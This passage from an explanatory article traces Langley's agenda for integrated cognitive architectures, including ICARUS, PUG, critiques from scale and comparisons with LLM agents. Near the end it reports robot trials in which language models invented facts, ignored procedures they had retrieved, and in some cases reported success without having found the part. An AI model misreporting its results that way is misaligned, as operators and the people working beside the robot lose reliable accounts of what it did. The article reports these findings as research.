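- **Reactivity and persistence:** how quickly the agent responds to unexpected events, and how well it keeps pursuing its goals despite them.
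- **Improvability:** how fast performance improves with added knowledge or experience.
- **Autonomy and extended operation:** how often the agent asks for instructions, and how long it can run before it fails or stops acting.

The versatility criterion covers much of Langley's claim about programming effort, in a form researchers could test. The survey does not score the four architectures on any of these criteria. The ICARUS experiments provide some evidence on improvability and scalability, but only for ICARUS.

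Even with scores, the order could depend on which criterion mattered most. Suppose a person takes block C off block B while the agent is still deciding what to do. ICARUS and Soar take in new perceptions as they work, so either could go straight to lifting B. PRODIGY might finish a plan that begins with lifting C, which would fail unless another part of the system monitored its execution. Developers did build a robot on PRODIGY that alternated between planning and acting. Planning the whole task first is safer, though, when the agent cannot undo a bad move.

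Langley and colleagues prefer controlled experiments to "simplistic competitions". An experiment has to give each architecture the same task and control for how much knowledge its programmers supply, or it may only show which team wrote better rules. This is hard to arrange. Laird reports that programs can't easily be converted between ACT-R and Soar. Some higher-level languages can compile into both, but only with significant difficulty.

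Another approach is to describe the architectures in common terms. Scheutz and Andronache (2004), in *The APOC Framework for the Comparison of Agent Architectures*, sketched how to translate ICARUS, PRODIGY and Soar into networks of components joined by four kinds of link. Their framework assigns resource requirements to components and links, so researchers could in principle compare how much processing two architectures need for the same task. But they note that Soar can be translated at several levels of detail, and the measured amount of processing might depend on the choice.

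Jones and Wray compared four agent frameworks of their own choosing in *Comparative Analysis of Frameworks for Knowledge-Intensive Intelligent Agents* (2006), published in the same special issue as Langley's article. They looked at the representations and processes each framework directly supports, and at how it handles commitment and reconsideration. In the block problem, the agent would commit when it decides to lift C, and reconsider when it drops that plan once C has gone. Jones and Wray used the similarities and differences they found to suggest how researchers might unify the frameworks or carry results from one to another.

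## What became of Langley's call for integrated systems?

Langley's call had its clearest effect on a small research community that he organised. Systems with broad abilities later came mainly from developers who trained large neural networks on vast amounts of data, without starting from a theory of the mind. Those developers have since given their models memories, tools and control loops, some of which resemble parts of the older architectures.

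### From a call to a community

The article's own influence is hard to show because researchers can cite several other Langley papers on the same subject. Langley's 2017 review of the field, *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, cited the 2009 survey and a 2009 paper on ICARUS, but not the *AI Magazine* article. Citations of Langley from around 2006 can also be mistaken for citations of this article. *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) quoted Langley as saying that mental states are "always grounded in real or imagined physical states". The article defends the same principle, but not in those words.

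In 2011 Langley organised an AAAI symposium called Advances in Cognitive Systems. A participant described it in EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), a blog post from a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Langley opened by arguing that AI had gone astray because faster computers let "dumb methods" work on limited problems, numerical scores rewarded small improvements on familiar tasks, researchers suffered from "theorem envy", and narrow applications made money. He had complained mostly about the division into subfields in 2006, but now he also blamed the incentives that kept it in place.

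The meeting drew 76 registrants. Choi presented extensions that let ICARUS learn from failures and observation, and another speaker described work to connect ICARUS to DIARC, software for controlling robots. Randy Jones, who had worked on TacAir-Soar, warned that anyone who adds a component to an architecture needs problems that require it. The participants also asked how to evaluate a complete system. Standard problem sets were too narrow, but it was no longer enough to show a system working on one new problem.

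Langley followed the symposium with an essay, "The Cognitive Systems Paradigm" (2012). *Editorial Introduction* (2017), from a later issue of *AI Magazine*, records that he wrote that mainstream AI had largely abandoned its original goal and that "we require a new name" for research still committed to it. In 2006 he had wanted AI to return to general intelligent systems, but now he proposed that the people who still cared about them work under a separate name. The community lasted, with its own journal and a conference that held its tenth annual meeting in 2022. It did not redirect the rest of AI, and in 2017 Langley still described research on how the parts of intelligence interact as the smaller movement.

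### PUG, the successor to ICARUS

Langley also kept building architectures. His PUG architecture retains the concepts and skills of ICARUS and adds continuous control, which a robot needs to choose speeds and angles as well as actions. *Motion Planning and Continuous Control in a Unified Cognitive Architecture* (Langley and Katz, 2022) presented the theory, and *A Unified Formalism for Constructing Embodied Agents* (Langley, Katz and Sridharan, 2023) described the accompanying programming language.

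Their example is a simulated robot that must reach a target with two obstacles in the way. In PUG, a concept can hold to any degree from 0 to 1. For the concept of being at an object, the degree depends on the gap between the robot's edge and the object's edge, up to a gap of 10:

degree of match = 1 − gap / 10

The skill for moving to an object sets the robot's speed from the amount by which the concept falls short:

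speed = 0.3 × (1 − degree of match)

At the start, the gap to the target is 5.45, so the concept holds to degree 0.455 and the speed is about 0.16. When the gap is 1, the degree is 0.9 and the speed is 0.03. The robot therefore slows down as it nears the target, although it has no rule for braking.

PUG plans a route by simulating the robot's movement and totaling the points for what happens. Reaching the target adds 10 points once, while overlapping an obstacle subtracts 20 points on every cycle it lasts. If the direct route runs into an obstacle, PUG adds an intention to pass it on one side, then simulates the new route and repairs it in the same way. It stops when it finds no further improvement. PUG uses the same concepts and skills for perception, movement and planning, which is the kind of unity Langley wanted in 2006.

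Langley and colleagues conceded that PUG as it stood "offers no new capabilities". They expected programming in its language to be much faster than in C or Python but, as in 2006, had no measurements to support this. They had yet to demonstrate PUG on physical robots. They left hierarchical skills and the learning of new ones, both central to ICARUS, for future work. Seventeen years after the article, Langley had a more unified account of movement but not a system with a wide range of abilities.

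### The three neglected topics

At the end of the 2006 article, Langley listed topics that researchers in cognitive architectures had neglected, including episodic memory (memory for particular past events), the understanding of other agents, and emotion.

The most progress has been on episodic memory. In 2009 Langley, Laird and Rogers were still asking for architectures that supported it directly. Langley's 2017 review mentions two architectures, EUREKA and an extension of PRODIGY, that stored past attempts at problems, but only to help solve similar problems by analogy. Soar's later episodic memory is not limited to that use.

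Progress on understanding other agents was more limited. According to Langley, both TacAir-Soar and a version of ACT-R for robots could construct at least simple models of what others believed and wanted. He illustrated what these systems still lacked with a story in which John, who wants a raise, tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. A human reader recognises this as blackmail. A traditional architecture could store every stated fact, but its rules fire only when all their conditions match. Because the story leaves the important facts unstated, a system has to make plausible assumptions to understand it.

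Emotion remained the most neglected topic. Simon had argued in 1967 that emotions help control attention, which matters to any agent with several goals. By 2017 researchers had built computational models of emotion, but Langley found few attempts to make them part of an architecture, and he called an attempt in Soar a rare exception. He suggested that this gap might share a cause with another, since most architectures kept no record of their own thinking. An agent may need to inspect such a record to feel disappointed, because it must compare what happened with what it wanted and expected.

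### The objection from scale

Langley's judgement in the same review that gradual statistical learning has "only a minor role in intelligence" has aged badly. His reason was that people share it with rats, pigeons and insects. That year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models, which developers train by statistical learning on an enormous scale.

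Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to argue against designs like Langley's in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He said that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off. As computing became cheaper, general methods of search and learning overtook the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

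This criticism also applies to cognitive architectures. By definition, an architecture fixes the machinery of a mind and leaves the knowledge open, but in practice people supplied much of the knowledge too, including every concept that the ICARUS driving agent started with. Vernon and colleagues had warned in 2007 that a designer's descriptions work near the conditions the designer had in mind, and that the further a system strays from those conditions, the more knowledge programmers have to add.

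The models of 2026 make the objection much stronger than it was in 2019. They can explain stories like John's without a hand-written theory of how stories work. Langley had used such a story to show what architectures could not do. The models also do well at the abstract reasoning he considered the core of intelligence.

Sutton's lesson is weaker on how much data learning requires. ICARUS could learn a skill from a single solved problem, and Langley and colleagues expected PUG's language to make learning from few examples possible. Large models learn from far more text than any person could read. Even someone who accepts everything Sutton wrote about performance still has a reason to study architectures if they want to know how people learn from so few examples.

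### Old patterns in new agents

Some researchers from the older tradition answer that language-model agents now have to solve problems that work on cognitive architectures had already identified. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) looked for solutions that recurred across Soar, ACT-R and related systems, and checked whether language-model agents used them too.

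ReAct, an influential method for building language-model agents, prompts the model to write down a thought before each action. This gives the agent part of the cycle of observing, deciding and acting found in cognitive architectures. Generative Agents simulates a village of language models with something close to episodic memory. Each villager stores observations and periodic reflections on them, and the system retrieves those that are recent, important and relevant. Unlike human memory, though, the system divides experience at fixed intervals, and a villager cannot deliberately try to remember something.

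Resemblances at this level are easy to find, since almost any agent that senses and acts will observe, decide and act in some form. Wray and colleagues say that their list is purposely inclusive and counts partial matches. They mention some proposals to borrow from cognitive architectures, but they don't show that the developers took these ideas from there, so parallel development is the safer description. There is also no visible link to Langley's article, which they don't cite, although they do cite Jones and Wray's paper from the same special issue.

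Their predictions are more useful because researchers can test them against later agents. They argue that mainstream language-model agents in 2025 lacked two patterns that would help them.

The first is reconsideration, in which a Soar agent drops an operator that no longer suits the situation. Suppose a language-model agent decides to fix a faulty program by rewriting one function, and a test then shows that the fault lies elsewhere. An agent with this pattern would explicitly record its commitment to the rewrite and regularly check whether to keep it. A ReAct agent does neither, so it changes course only if the model happens to write a thought about doing so. Wray and colleagues add that language models tend to resist major changes of direction in the text they are producing.

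The second is knowledge compilation, which turns a long piece of reasoning into something the agent can reuse immediately, as in Soar's chunking and ACT-R's production compilation. An agent that takes twenty steps to work out how a company's booking system operates should need far fewer the next day. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, does part of this by saving programs that work. Reflexion, another agent, saves notes on its mistakes, but they help mainly with repeated attempts at the same task. ExpeL draws more general lessons but needs a separate training stage, whereas Soar learns while it works. Wray and colleagues also expect the return of an old problem, that as an agent saves more knowledge, finding the right piece may take more work than it saves. PRODIGY discarded some of its learned rules for this reason.

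### Robots as a test case

Mohan Sridharan, one of Langley's co-authors on PUG, thinks this approach concedes too much. In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, he criticises the search for cognitive patterns in language models for restating well-known ideas within a single, narrow kind of representation. He cites Langley's 2017 review when linking his own principles to cognitive architectures, so Langley's influence is visible here. He argues that robots must revise their knowledge quickly, with few examples and limited computing power, while large models learn in big batches and may behave arbitrarily in new situations. He wants robot designers to combine several kinds of representation and to treat deep networks as one tool among many.

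Sridharan's best example concerns teamwork with unfamiliar partners. Each agent reasons logically about the task and uses small decision trees to predict what its teammates will do. He reports that, with about 5,000 training examples, this worked better than leading alternatives that used several hundred thousand. It is also some progress on understanding other agents, a topic Langley considered neglected. The example shows what designed knowledge can do for one kind of problem, but not how to get the breadth of a large language model.

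In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) argued that an agent's ability to notice what it doesn't know, diagnose faults and choose actions by their consequences comes from an architecture that reasons over explicit knowledge, not from scaling up language models. Their robot system, HARMONIC, has a lower layer that moves the robot and an upper layer that reasons, which is normally the cognitive architecture OntoAgent. They replaced OntoAgent with six language models in turn and left the rest of the system unchanged.

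The robot had to help a ship's mechanic diagnose an overheating engine and then fetch a new thermostat. Before setting off, it needed to ask what the thermostat looked like and where to find it. Each model tried the task five times with only its own knowledge and five times with access to written versions of OntoAgent's procedures, for 60 trials in all.

| Behaviour | Own knowledge | With procedures |
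|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking what it needed to know | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 100% | 57% |
| Reasoned about causes before reading the service log | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts in the diagnosis, average per trial | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis | 43% | 93% |
| Chose the right command for the search | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% |

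The models had two faults that are serious in a robot that works beside people. First, they often had the right instructions and didn't follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fetching procedure in 80 percent of its trials and never followed it. Second, when the models had the procedures, they expressed uncertainty much more often but didn't invent fewer facts.

The results also bear on reconsideration. In 15 trials, a model chose a command that drives the robot along a route without stopping when it sees the part. The model was then too slow to notice the part and order a stop. No model recovered from this choice. Some drove in loops, and others reported success without having found anything. At least for these models in this setting, the gap that Wray and colleagues had predicted remained in March 2026.

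The claim about scaling goes well beyond the evidence. Oruganti and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from three companies, which differ in training as well as size, and ran only five trials for each model in each condition. To test scaling, they would need models that differ mainly in size or amount of training, and enough trials to see a trend. OntoAgent's perfect scores also mean little, because its own behaviour in this scenario defined the correct answers. On one measure, models earned credit for suggesting causes before they read the service log, though a sensible mechanic might read the log first. The team acknowledges using a single task and not giving the models OntoAgent's full knowledge.

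Oruganti and colleagues have a better argument about engineering. A developer could make a language model safer by adding a program that blocks every movement until the robot has the information it needs. They reply that such additions gradually rebuild what a cognitive architecture provides from the start. They may be right, but a developer who adds checks one at a time can stop once the robot is reliable enough, without adopting the rest of the architecture.

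### The same model in different surroundings

The software around a language model partly determines what it can do. In the trials by Oruganti and colleagues, the same six models finished the task far more often when they had a tool for looking up procedures.

This gives some support to Langley's view that a system's abilities depend on how its parts work together. It doesn't support the stronger idea of a unified theory, because the models read the procedures as ordinary text and the team could add the tool without changing anything inside the models.

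Of the three paradigms Langley compared, a single language-model agent most resembles a blackboard system. The agent's shared memory is its context, the text the model reads at each step, which holds the goal, earlier steps and tool results. However, the model usually chooses which tool to run, whereas a blackboard system relies on matching patterns. Several agents that send messages to one another form a multi-agent system. Neither arrangement has the mutual constraint Langley expected of a cognitive architecture. Developers can add or replace a tool without redesigning the model, and the HARMONIC team could connect six different models through the same interface.

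The model itself fits none of the three paradigms. Its abilities in language, planning and factual recall all depend on one set of trained weights, so they may be more tightly integrated than the parts of ICARUS. But this integration came from training rather than from a designer's hypothesis about the mind, so the model's success doesn't test such a hypothesis in the way Newell hoped an architecture would.
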